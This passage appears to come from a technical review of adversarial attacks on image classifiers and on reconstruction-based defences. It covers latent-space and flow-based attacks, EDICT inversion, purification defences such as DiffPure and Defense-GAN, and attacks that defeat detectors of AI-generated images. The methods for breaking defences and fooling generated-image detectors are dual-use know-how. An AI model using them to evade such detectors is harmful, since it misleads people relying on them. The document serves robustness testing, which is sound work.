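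A targeted attack, which has to produce a chosen wrong label, starts from a photograph of the target class. Encoding that photograph directly would fail, because the residual method would add the source photograph's lost detail, x − x̂, to it. Khine and colleagues subtract this detail from the target photograph before encoding it, so that adding the detail back roughly restores the target. If the resulting image still isn't in the target class, they adjust its code with up to 50 steps of gradient-based optimisation. This adjustment needs a classifier's gradients, which a decision-based attacker can't get from the victim model.

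For each victim, they attacked 200 correctly labelled photographs of 224 × 224 pixels in the untargeted test, where any wrong label counts as a success, and 200 pairs in the targeted test. The table gives LGC's averages after 5,000 queries. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Dataset | Victim | SSIM, untargeted | LPIPS, untargeted | SSIM, targeted | LPIPS, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
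| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.996 | 0.017 | 0.906 | 0.144 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 0.939 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.992 | 0.019 | 0.932 | 0.140 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 0.994 | 0.015 | 0.967 | 0.058 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 0.933 | 0.116 |
| Places365 | DenseNet161 | 0.996 | 0.010 | 0.938 | 0.108 |

The paper's abstract claims an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01 at 5,000 queries. The SSIM claim holds only for untargeted attacks. The LPIPS claim holds for none of these victim models, though some come close. Only a test on a face identity classifier clearly meets it, with an LPIPS of 0.007.

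The images are still much closer to the originals than an ordinary decoder's output would be. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average L2 change after 5,000 untargeted queries is 2.85, or a PSNR of about 43 dB. FLUX.1's autoencoder reaches 31 to 33 dB in most ImageNet tests without any attack. Pixel attacks sometimes make smaller L2 changes. Against ViT after 10,000 queries, the average is 1.71 for CGBA, the pixel attack from which LGC takes its search, and 3.10 for LGC.

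Khine and colleagues used one autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, for all their main tests, including those on Places365 and on faces from CelebAMask-HQ. The residual method probably helps here, because the autoencoder only has to supply changes that affect the victim model and doesn't have to reproduce a face accurately.

On faces, they compare LGC with Latent-HSJA using the LPIPS values that Na and colleagues published. Those values leave out Latent-HSJA's reconstruction error, so the comparison favours Latent-HSJA. LGC still has the lower LPIPS from 3,000 queries onwards (0.015 versus 0.072 for identity and 0.022 versus 0.041 for gender), but its LPIPS is higher after 1,000 queries to the gender classifier (0.111 versus 0.052).

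#### What the dimension theorem leaves open

Khine and colleagues credit part of LGC's efficiency to a larger search space. They say using differences between decoded images effectively doubles the space, from k dimensions to 2k for a code of k numbers. But their theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the set of differences ever reaches 2k dimensions. With the strip's decoder, the difference between any two outputs also has matching pairs of pixels, so the set of differences has only two dimensions, the same as the decoder's range, rather than four.

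LGC also doesn't search all these differences. It keeps D(E(x)) fixed for each photograph and varies only z′, so before clipping, the images it can reach form a copy of the decoder's range, shifted by x − x̂. The shift doesn't change the dimension, which is at most k. It does make the searched set pass through x, so a small enough change to the code gives an image close to x. This explains the small distances without any extra dimensions. Even a dimension of 2k would not guarantee that the set contains an adversarial image near x or that a search would find one quickly.

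Removing the residual and repeating the test, which is called an ablation, could show how much the residual contributes. Khine and colleagues publish only example pictures from their ablation. Without the residual, images after 10,000 queries are blurred, have distorted colours and lack fine detail. The pictures confirm that reconstruction error is visible, but they don't show how many queries the residual saves. Distances and success rates for the same search without the residual would show this.

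The choice of autoencoder still matters after its reconstruction error cancels out. When Khine and colleagues replaced their VGG16-based autoencoder with one based on ResNet-50, the average L2 change after 5,000 queries rose from 12.0 to 18.6 in targeted attacks on ViT. LGC's final images also lie almost on the decision boundary, so a tester should check whether they still fool the victim model when saved as 8-bit files.

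### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a generative model made entirely of reversible steps. In a typical step, the affine coupling layer, the model splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves b unchanged and replaces a with

a′ = s(b) · a + t(b)

where s and t are neural networks. Since b is still available afterwards, the model can compute s(b) and t(b) again and recover the first half exactly:

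a = (a′ − t(b)) / s(b)

For example, if a = 0.4, s(b) = 2 and t(b) = 0.5, then a′ = 1.3, and (1.3 − 0.5) / 2 returns 0.4. The networks s and t don't have to be reversible themselves. Later layers swap the halves so that every number changes.

A flow's code has as many numbers as the image. The flow loses nothing except through rounding error, but a search through its codes has as many values to vary as a search through the pixels.

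*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) uses a flow for a score-based attack. It computes a photograph's exact code and starts its search nearby. In each round, it draws 20 codes from a normal distribution, decodes them and moves the centre of the distribution towards codes that reduce the victim's margin for the correct label. Before each query, it projects the image back to within 8/255 of the raw photograph in the L∞ norm. The result therefore always stays within the budget, which Latent Transfer Attack's soft penalty could not ensure.

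Each code number can affect many pixels at once, so even independent random changes to the code give connected patterns in the picture.

Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AdvFlow with NATTACK, which runs a similar search without a flow, on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. Against an ordinary classifier, AdvFlow succeeded 99.4% of the time with an average of 949 queries, while NATTACK succeeded 100% of the time with an average of 238. Against three classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, AdvFlow succeeded 40 to 41% of the time and NATTACK 37 to 39%, and AdvFlow used fewer than half as many queries.

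AdvFlow was also tested with an untrained flow, whose weights were random. Such a flow is just as reversible, so it has no reconstruction error either. A detector that looks for unusual features inside the classifier detected these attacks with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for NATTACK and 62.2% for AdvFlow with the trained flow. Exact inversion alone evidently doesn't make an attack hard to detect. The trained flow's advantage over NATTACK was much smaller on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the same detector's accuracy was 60.9% for the trained flow and 68.2% for NATTACK.

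A flow can output every possible image, including static, so the fact that it can produce an image is not evidence that the image is natural. That evidence has to come from the probability the flow assigns to the image or from human judgment.

### Exact inversion of diffusion models

Ordinary DDIM inversion is inexact because it needs a noise estimate at a code it hasn't found yet. Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022), in *EDICT*, solve this by borrowing the idea of the coupling layer. They keep two copies of the code, z and y, and use each copy to estimate the noise in the other. Without a correction described below, one denoising step is

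z_{t−1} = a_t z_t + b_t ε(y_t, t)

y_{t−1} = a_t y_t + b_t ε(z_{t−1}, t)

To run the step backwards, EDICT starts with the copy that changed last:

y_t = [y_{t−1} − b_t ε(z_{t−1}, t)] / a_t

z_t = [z_{t−1} − b_t ε(y_t, t)] / a_t

Every noise estimate on the right-hand side uses a code that is already known. In the earlier one-number example, with a_t = 1, b_t = −0.1 and a noise estimate equal to the code itself, both copies start at 1. Inversion gives y = 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 and then z = 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.11. Denoising gives z = 1.11 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 1 and then y = 1.1 − 0.1 × 1 = 1, whereas DDIM returned 0.99.

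The two copies can drift apart over the 50 or so steps of a real pipeline, which distorts the images. EDICT therefore moves the copies towards each other after every denoising step:

z ← pz + (1 − p)y, then y ← py + (1 − p)z

with p usually set to 0.93. This mixing is also reversible, but it magnifies rounding errors during inversion. It multiplies the difference between the copies by p² in each denoising step, so inversion has to divide by p². Over 50 steps with p = 0.93, the mixing alone enlarges a difference about 1,400 times. Half precision, the 16-bit format in which the model normally runs, has a rounding error of up to 0.0005 for numbers near 1, which would grow to about 0.7. Wallace and colleagues use double precision instead, where the rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁶ and remains negligible after the same magnification.

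EDICT was tested with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. The table gives the mean squared error between the raw photographs and their reconstructions, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

| Pipeline | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 0.01526 | 0.01526 |
| EDICT, with or without a text prompt | 0.01526 | 0.01526 |
| DDIM inversion, no prompt | 0.03008 | 0.01896 |
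| DDIM inversion, with a prompt | 0.41818 | 0.50935 |

EDICT adds no measurable error of its own, but it recovers only the code exactly, and the autoencoder still decodes that code with its usual error. The remaining error is 0.062 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost 16 steps out of 255, and the PSNR is 24.2 dB. Only a diffusion model that works directly on pixels would return the raw photograph.

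The inversion is also exact only if the denoising uses the same steps, prompt and guidance scale, and starts from both copies.

Later work has concentrated on EDICT's computation and accuracy. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) notes that EDICT runs the network twice as often as DDIM and seeks an exact method without the extra computation. *Rex* (2025), which presents a newer family of reversible methods, cites a proof that EDICT's error in a single step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. Halving the step size halves the error per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total error need not fall. This error is EDICT's deviation from the path that the diffusion model defines. It doesn't affect the return to the original code, but it could make images from altered codes less realistic.

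A tester can remove the autoencoder's error by combining the two approaches. The tester denoises the altered and unaltered codes, decodes both, and adds the difference between the decoded images to the raw photograph. The error would also cancel with DDIM inversion, as long as the subtracted image had gone through the same pipeline. But if DDIM has turned the photograph into a different picture, as it often does with a prompt, the difference will not line up with the objects in the original. Exact inversion keeps this mismatch as small as the autoencoder allows.

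### Test images from the decoder's own range

A tester can also replace the photographs with images that the decoder reproduces exactly, instead of correcting the pipeline. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on a surface, which they call a manifold, and treat the set of images a decoder can produce as an approximation of it. They therefore call a latent-space attack "on-manifold" if its result stays within that set.

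Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of this kind, called On-Manifold ImageNet, in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN, G, on the training set. For each photograph, they searched for the code w that minimised the sum of the LPIPS and the average L1 difference between G(w) and the photograph. They then used G(w) as the original image, so its exact code was known even if G(w) matched the photograph poorly.

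They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the generated images in several ways and attacked them with a 50-step search. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and the on-manifold attack could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. They also tested the classifiers on the raw photographs. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Training | Generated, no attack | Generated, pixel attack | Generated, on-manifold attack | Raw, no attack | Raw, pixel attack |
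|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| With pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 71.1% | 37.3% |
| With on-manifold attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| With both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 74.7% | 34.6% |

Training against one kind of attack gives little protection from the other. Reconstruction error can't explain this result, because the unattacked images have none. The two limits are in different units, so the table doesn't show which kind of attack is stronger for a change of the same size.

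The drawback of using images with exact codes is that the ordinarily trained classifier is 7.5 percentage points less accurate on raw photographs. Training with both attacks reduces this loss to 3.2 points. The classifiers rank the same under pixel attack on both kinds of image. There are no on-manifold results for raw photographs because those photographs have no exact codes, so testing them would bring back the reconstruction error.

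An existing classifier trained on photographs may mislabel the reconstruction G(w) before any attack, and excluding those images would skew the test toward images that reconstruct well. The label for G(w) also comes from the original photograph, so people should check that G(w) still shows the same object.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. A classifier trained with pixel attacks kept 50.2% accuracy under a pixel attack but only 8.5% under an attack on a generative model's codes. Their ImageNet figures aren't independent support because they repeat those of Lin, Lau and colleagues almost exactly. Xiao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the decoded images can be far from the originals.

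They also tried a version with a limit on the L2 change. It changes the raw image only along the directions in which training images of that class vary most. This works like a residual method with a linear decoder, so it has no reconstruction error. The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 12% when it used the 500 directions with the most variation, out of 3,072, and to 22% when it used the 500 with the least. On-manifold changes still have an advantage here, but it is much smaller than the gap between 50.2% and 8.5% might suggest.

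#### Letters with a known generator

On-Manifold ImageNet's generator reproduces its own images exactly but only approximates real photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) removes this approximation with a synthetic dataset called FONTS. A program makes its 28 × 28 pixel images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Each image's code consists of the letter, typeface and transformation settings used to make it, so no encoder has to estimate the code. The same program serves as the decoder.

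Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires that the victim model misclassify the example and that the original label still be the most probable one under the true data distribution. The original label is easier to preserve on FONTS because an attack can change the transformation without changing the letter. The correct label can still be in doubt, since an H rotated by 90° looks much like an I with serifs.

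Stutz and colleagues first attacked the test images by changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. They then searched for the closest image that the program could generate with the same letter and typeface, which was almost always the original test image. Ordinary pixel attacks therefore move images in a direction nearly perpendicular to the set of images the program can generate. With a learned decoder, reconstruction error would have made this measurement less accurate.

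They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the victim's ordinary test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed unless the training included such attacks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to label new images correctly. On FONTS this is almost true by definition, because the program could have produced every attacked letter as a test image.

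The link is weaker for real images, which required learning a separate decoder for each class. Training on on-manifold attacks greatly improved accuracy on FONTS, but the benefit shrank as the data became harder for the decoder to reproduce. On CelebA faces, most of the on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A result from FONTS can therefore test a theory about attacks precisely, but it can't predict their success rate on photographs.

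### Which claim each method supports

The last column applies only if the victim labels the unattacked image correctly, the attack doesn't change the image's true label, and the attack still works after the image is saved as an 8-bit file. Estimating a success rate for raw images in general also requires a representative sample of photographs.

| Method | Result of decoding an unaltered code | What remains | Claim it can support |
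|---|---|---|---|
| Residual method (Latent Geometric Chords) | Raw image | Clipping; lost detail stays in place | The attack caused the error, at a measured distance from the raw image |
| Normalising flow (AdvFlow) | Raw image | Tiny rounding errors | The attack caused the error, at a measured distance from the raw image |
| Exact inversion of a pixel diffusion model | Raw image | Rounding errors that inversion magnifies | The attack caused the error, at a measured distance from the raw image |
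| Exact inversion of a latent diffusion model (EDICT) | Reconstruction | The autoencoder's full error | The attack changed the label of the reconstruction |
| Images from a learned generator (On-Manifold ImageNet) | Generated test image | Difference between generated images and photographs | The attack caused the error on a generated image |
| Images from a known generator (FONTS) | Synthetic test image | Difference between letters and photographs | A theory about on-manifold attacks holds or fails on synthetic data |

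## Testing defences and detectors that reconstruct their input

Some defences and detectors reconstruct every image they receive. A purification defence passes an image through a generative model before classifying it, in the hope of removing an attacker's changes. Some detectors of AI-generated images reconstruct an image to measure how much it changes. Reconstruction is part of the system being tested in these cases, so the tester shouldn't remove its error or subtract it from the result. If a purifier blurs an unattacked stop sign so much that the classifier misreads it, that counts as the system's error. The perturbation budget limits only the attacker's change to the submitted image, however much the purifier then changes it.

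### The trade-off in purification

A purified system labels an image x as f(T(x)), where T is the reconstruction step and f is the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels a four-pixel strip "two-tone" if the third pixel exceeds the first by more than 0.55. The strip (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) has a difference of 0.6, so it gets that label. An attacker changes the first and third pixels by 0.04 each to get (0.24, 0.2, 0.76, 0.8), which reduces the difference to 0.52, and the classifier mislabels the strip. Reconstruction averages the first two pixels and the last two, returning (0.22, 0.22, 0.78, 0.78). The difference is now 0.56, so the label is correct again.

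An attacker who knows about the averaging changes both pixels of each pair by 0.04. The result, (0.24, 0.24, 0.76, 0.76), passes through the autoencoder unchanged, and the classifier mislabels it. Purification works only if the attack depends on detail that the classifier can do without. A more faithful autoencoder wouldn't help, because a perfect one would return both attacked strips as they are. A coarser one that averaged all four pixels would remove both attacks, but it would also turn every strip a uniform grey.

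An early experiment shows the same trade-off in photographs. In *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, Luo and Pfister (2018) compared JPEG compression with a VAE that reconstructs an image in square patches. They used 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. The classifier Inception V3 labelled 94.5% of them correctly before any attack. The attack, FGSM, shifts every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. The table gives the accuracy under a weak attack, where the L2 norm of the change is 1.0% of the image's L2 norm, and under a strong one, where it is 16.7%. The compression ratios follow from the code sizes.

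| Defence | Accuracy, weak attack | Accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 25.3% |
| JPEG, quality 23 | 86.0% | 40.1% |
| JPEG, quality 10 (coarser) | 76.8% | 54.8% |
| VAE, 16 × 16 patches, ratio 1.5 | 80.2% | 47.0% |
| VAE, 32 × 32 patches, ratio 6 | 78.2% | 51.2% |
| VAE, 64 × 64 patches, ratio 12 | 76.2% | 56.3% |

Coarser reconstruction lowers accuracy under the weak attack and raises it under the strong one, for both JPEG and the VAE. The coarser JPEG setting becomes more accurate than the finer one when the attack reaches about 3% of the image's norm.

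These figures don't show how well either defence would hold up against an informed attacker. Luo and Pfister call the attacks white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights, but the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. Luo and Pfister also trained the VAE on patches from the same 1,000 photographs. The attack was weak, since accuracy without a defence rose from 21.3% to 25.3% as the change grew from 5.2% to 16.7%.

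### When the test covers only part of the system

Many early tests attacked the classifier without the defence and then passed the resulting images through the defence. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that this can mislead, because a system may have a high error rate under the worst allowed changes even when a particular attack fails to find them. They call the gap between the true error rate and the measured one the system's obscurity to that attack.

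The clearest example from Uesato and colleagues is a denoising autoencoder that had won a competition for defences. Its developers trained it to turn attacked images into ones that give nearly the same classifier outputs as the clean originals. Their "white-box" test used attacks made against the undefended classifier, as a surrogate for the full system. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 2/255, the system kept 75% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

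For such a denoiser, "perfect reconstruction" could mean reproducing the input exactly or recovering the clean original from every attacked image. Exact reproduction would leave the system as vulnerable as the bare classifier, whose accuracy was also 0% at this budget, while recovering the original would let the system withstand the attack. The 75% suggests that the denoiser came close to recovering the originals, but only for attacks computed on a different system.

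Some reconstruction steps have no useful gradient, which makes them harder to attack and can make them seem more robust than they are. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has either no effect or a sudden one. Uesato and colleagues therefore used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient. SPSA slightly raises or lowers every pixel value in a random pattern, tries the opposite pattern and estimates a useful direction from the difference in output. It cut the accuracy of a JPEG-protected ImageNet classifier from 15% to 0%. It also cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% to below 10%, at a budget of 8/255, against PixelDefend, which moves an image towards one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability.

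Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a different method, BPDA, to reduce accuracy under PixelDefend to 9%. BPDA runs the real reconstruction step on the forward pass but uses the gradient of a simpler function on the backward pass. For a purifier, this can be the function that returns its input unchanged. The approximation works because a purifier's output resembles its input, so more faithful reconstruction can make the attacker's gradient more accurate.

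#### Defense-GAN and imperfect projection

Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that its generator G can produce:

T(x) = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

Projecting an image onto the generator's range should remove an attack if adversarial images lie outside that range. Athalye and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They searched for codes from which the generator produced an image that was close to a real digit but that the classifier mislabelled, and succeeded for every digit. The average L2 distance from the raw digit was 46% larger than for an attack on the unprotected classifier. Part of that distance is reconstruction error.

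A perfect projection would leave an adversarial image unchanged if it was already in the generator's range, so the defence would have 0% accuracy on these images. But the real Defense-GAN runs gradient descent from several random starting codes and often ends up at a different image. This changed the adversarial digits enough that the attack failed. A second attack, which used BPDA to approximate the projection's gradient, reduced accuracy to 55%.

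The remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes from errors in the projection, not from the principle behind the defence. Improving the search for z* would reduce the reconstruction error and might make the system easier to attack. The 55% is only an upper limit on the system's accuracy under the best possible attack, because an attack that better approximates the faulty projection could lower it further.

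### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise masks the attacker's pattern, and the model fills in plausible detail. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the object. The defence is appealing largely because it works on an existing classifier without retraining it.

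Diffusion purification is also hard to test because an exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step. Ordinary software stores all the intermediate results, which can exceed a graphics card's memory. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient but gives only an approximation in practice. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes a method that stores only the image and the noise at each step and recomputes everything else when needed. This gives exact gradients but takes more computing time.

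The other difficulty is that purification is random, so the same image gives a different result each time. To handle this, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random purifications, 20 in this case. The system's final prediction can use one purification or the average of many.

The table gives Du and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and figures they quote from earlier papers. DiffAttack here is an attack on purifiers, unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name in earlier sections. The energy-based purifier changes an image in small, noisy steps towards images that score as more realistic under a learned function.

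| Purifier | Gradient method | Purifications per prediction | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure's type) | Adjoint, as published | – | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| | DiffAttack, as published | – | 87.5% | 46.9% |
| | DiffAttack, rerun | 1 | 89.0% | 55.5% |
| | DiffAttack, rerun | 50 | 93.3% | 61.6% |
| | Exact | 1 | 89.0% | 45.7% |
| | Exact | 50 | 93.3% | 42.8% |
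| Discrete diffusion | DiffAttack, rerun | 50 | 89.8% | 67.7% |
| | Exact | 50 | 92.9% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based | Exact | 50 | 85.7% | 6.1% |

DiffPure's published accuracy of 70.6% is about 28 percentage points above the lowest result for its type. The gradients may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also used different procedures. The rerun of DiffAttack is a fairer comparison because Du and colleagues checked its images the same way as their own. With 50 purifications, exact gradients lower accuracy by a further 19 points for continuous diffusion and 32 for discrete diffusion.

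Averaging over 50 purifications raises accuracy under DiffAttack but lowers it under the exact attack. If a single purification of an attacked image leads to the right label 60% of the time, the average of 50 will usually be right, but if it does so only 40% of the time, the average will usually be wrong. Averaging therefore gives the right label for many images on which a weak attack narrowly fails, and the wrong label for many on which a strong attack narrowly succeeds.

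The way a tester counts successes also affects the measured accuracy. Suppose the system mislabels an unattacked image after 10% of purifications. A tester who makes 20 independent attempts and stops at the first error will record a success 88% of the time, even if the attack does nothing. Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the final attacked image and purifying it again with fresh noise. This difference in counting may be one reason DiffAttack's published accuracy is lower than the rerun's.

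Purification doesn't clearly beat the older method of training a classifier on adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues each measured 47% accuracy for such a classifier on CIFAR-10 at about the same budget, compared with 42.8% here for continuous diffusion. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough.

#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent papers recognise these problems, but their tests still differ in ways that could change how defences rank. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) says Lee and Kim (2023) established PGD with EOT as the standard test for diffusion purifiers. It uses 20 random repeats on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but takes its gradients from a surrogate process. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate accuracy. Its purifier needs only 38 denoising steps, so the attack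 can use full gradients, again with 20 repeats. It tests 512 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much an attack's success can depend on how its gradients are computed. At a budget of 8/255, an attack with gradients from a substitute network left a diffusion purifier's accuracy at 69%, no lower than without an attack. Another attack computed gradients through the whole of a weaker defence, which used nine denoising steps, and accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack's 100 iterations. The 28.1% seems to cover only images that the system labelled correctly before the attack, because the paper multiplies it by the unattacked accuracy of 70.7% to get 19.9%. The second attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards, which suggests why testers are tempted by substitutes that need less computation.

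*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy for a purifier that alters an image to reduce its expected reconstruction error, compared with a previous best of 39.16% in the same kind of test. The test is stricter than most because the attacker knows the purifier's random number generator. But the attack uses BPDA's approximate gradients and only 20 steps. Athalye and colleagues ran 100 to 10,000 steps and found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The 69% can't be compared with the 42.8% for continuous diffusion until someone attacks this purifier with exact gradients or a long gradient-free search.

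*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses one of the stronger test designs, with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps, 20 repeats, and perturbations of up to 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 1 in the L2 norm. It says that AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but it still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to compare its purifier with adversarially trained classifiers. That comparison may therefore overstate the purifier's robustness.

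### Reconstruction error as a sign of an attack

A system can also try to detect an attack instead of removing it. In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) found that an ordinary GAN isn't much use for this, because an attack may hardly change how well the generator can reproduce the image. They instead make the generator reproduce the image as a member of the class the classifier predicted. If an attack makes the classifier read a 6 as a 7, the generator has to imitate the 6 with a 7, so the reconstruction error is large.

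Wang and colleagues mainly assume an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector, though they also include a white-box test. Uesato and colleagues found that knowledge of the detector made a large difference when they tested a related one, which flags images to which a generative model assigns low probability. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 but none of the attacks that also took the detector into account.

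### Detecting AI-generated images

Other detectors use reconstruction error to recognise generated images. A latent diffusion model produces every picture by decoding a code, so the picture lies in its decoder's range, and the model's autoencoder can usually reconstruct it more accurately than it can reconstruct a photograph. In the four-pixel example, any strip that the decoder has generated comes back unchanged, unlike the raw strip x.

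AEROBLADE applies this principle directly. It encodes and decodes an image and measures the LPIPS between input and output:

score = LPIPS(x, D(E(x)))

A low score suggests that the image came from the matching generator. The detector needs a threshold but no training, and it can take the lowest score from several autoencoders to cover several generators. DIRE uses the full diffusion process instead. It inverts the image to noise, denoises it again and passes the pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction to a classifier trained on real and generated images.

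Even without an attacker, the method can mistake a smooth photograph for a generated image, because the photograph can also reconstruct almost perfectly, as the strip (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) does. Two successors to AEROBLADE try to correct for this. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. More faithful autoencoders make detection harder because they reconstruct real photographs well too.

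*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tested how such detectors respond to deliberate changes to images. LaRE², in the table, measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to an image's code. The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

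| | Jiang and colleagues, April | Demchenko and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | DIRE, LaRE², AEROBLADE | AEROBLADE, HFI, RDD |
| Generators | ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX, VQDM | Midjourney v5, FLUX.1-schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Test images | 5,000 real and 5,000 generated for each generator | 100 real and 300 generated in total |
| Images attacked | Real and generated | Generated only |
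| L∞ budget | 8/255 | 1/255 to 10/255 |
| Before the attack | Reliable; DIRE almost perfect on the generator it was trained on | Best with the matching autoencoder |
| After the attack | Accuracy close to 0% | AUROC of 0.5 or lower, generally from 3/255 or 4/255 |

An accuracy near 0% means that the attack made the detectors mistake nearly every real image for a generated one, and vice versa. When Jiang and colleagues used attacks made for a different detector and generator, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, often because the detector put every image in the same category, which gives exactly 50% on a balanced test set.

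In a control using random noise with the same maximum size as the attacks, DIRE kept about 85% accuracy on FLUX images and LaRE² about 75%, so damage to the image alone can't explain the collapse in accuracy under attack. The attacks exploit how small the detectors' signal is. For DIRE, the attack changed the measured pixel differences by about 90% of their original size.

Purifying attacked images before detection didn't restore accuracy, which mostly stayed near 50%. In one set of results, purifying unattacked images reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. A purifier moves every image towards what a generator would produce, which erases the difference that these detectors measure.

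The evidence on adversarial training is less clear. DIRE's accuracy under attack was at most 3.4% after adversarial training, but Jiang and colleagues saved computing time by altering the extracted differences during training instead of attacking the images. DIRE's classifier was therefore never trained on the differences that a real attack produces. LaRE² reached 90.3% on FLUX but only 23% to 39% on the other three generators. The FLUX result is so far from the others that it needs checking with a gradient-free attack.

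In the August study, RDD held up slightly better than the other detectors, and attacks designed for one autoencoder also worked against others. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors a little, but stronger compression did not. The sample is small, with 100 real images and about 100 from each generator, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08. That margin is too small to affect the main finding.

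The claim that people can't see these changes has weaker support, because Demchenko and colleagues base it on LPIPS and SSIM. At 3/255, their two kinds of attack both had SSIM values of about 0.96, but their LPIPS values were about 0.24 and 0.38. Images from Latent Transfer Attack had an LPIPS close to 0.24, and people usually recognised them as modified. The images and types of change differ, so only a test with people could show whether they can see the changes made by Demchenko and colleagues' attacks.

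### What a valid test has to include

The tester should state what the attacker knows about the classifier, the reconstruction model and its settings, and whether the attacker can predict the random draws or knows only their distribution. A defence that works only while it is secret may still be useful, but its developers shouldn't describe it as robust to white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues add that artificially limiting the attacker's computing time makes little sense, because a slow attack can still succeed.

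The attack must target the complete system, using exact gradients where possible. Approximate gradients can be enough to prove a weakness. Jiang and colleagues approximated them with the adjoint method, and the detectors still failed. If an attack with approximate gradients fails, the approximation may be the cause, so the tester should also try a gradient-free attack. For a system that projects images onto a generator's range, the test must also include adversarial images that already lie within that range.

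An image counts as correctly handled only if the system withstands every attack on it in the test. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on entirely different images. The system then withstands both attacks on only 20% of images, which reporting the two results separately would not show.

The tester should evaluate a random system on fresh random draws after the attack has finished, since an attack can overfit to the draws used in its search. The tester should also report separately how many repeats the attack used and how many the final prediction used. If the deployed system will purify each image once, the test should include that setting.

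The tester should run unattacked images through the classifier with and without reconstruction. This is the same as the reconstruction-only control, but here it measures how much the defence reduces accuracy on unattacked images. The tester should also try images with random noise of the same size as the attack. If the purifier's strength is adjustable, the tester needs to design a new attack for each setting, because an attack designed for light purification may fail against heavy purification even when a new one would succeed.

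Several results suggest that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons, according to Athalye and colleagues:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the system's weights works better than one with access.
- Random search finds adversarial images that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.
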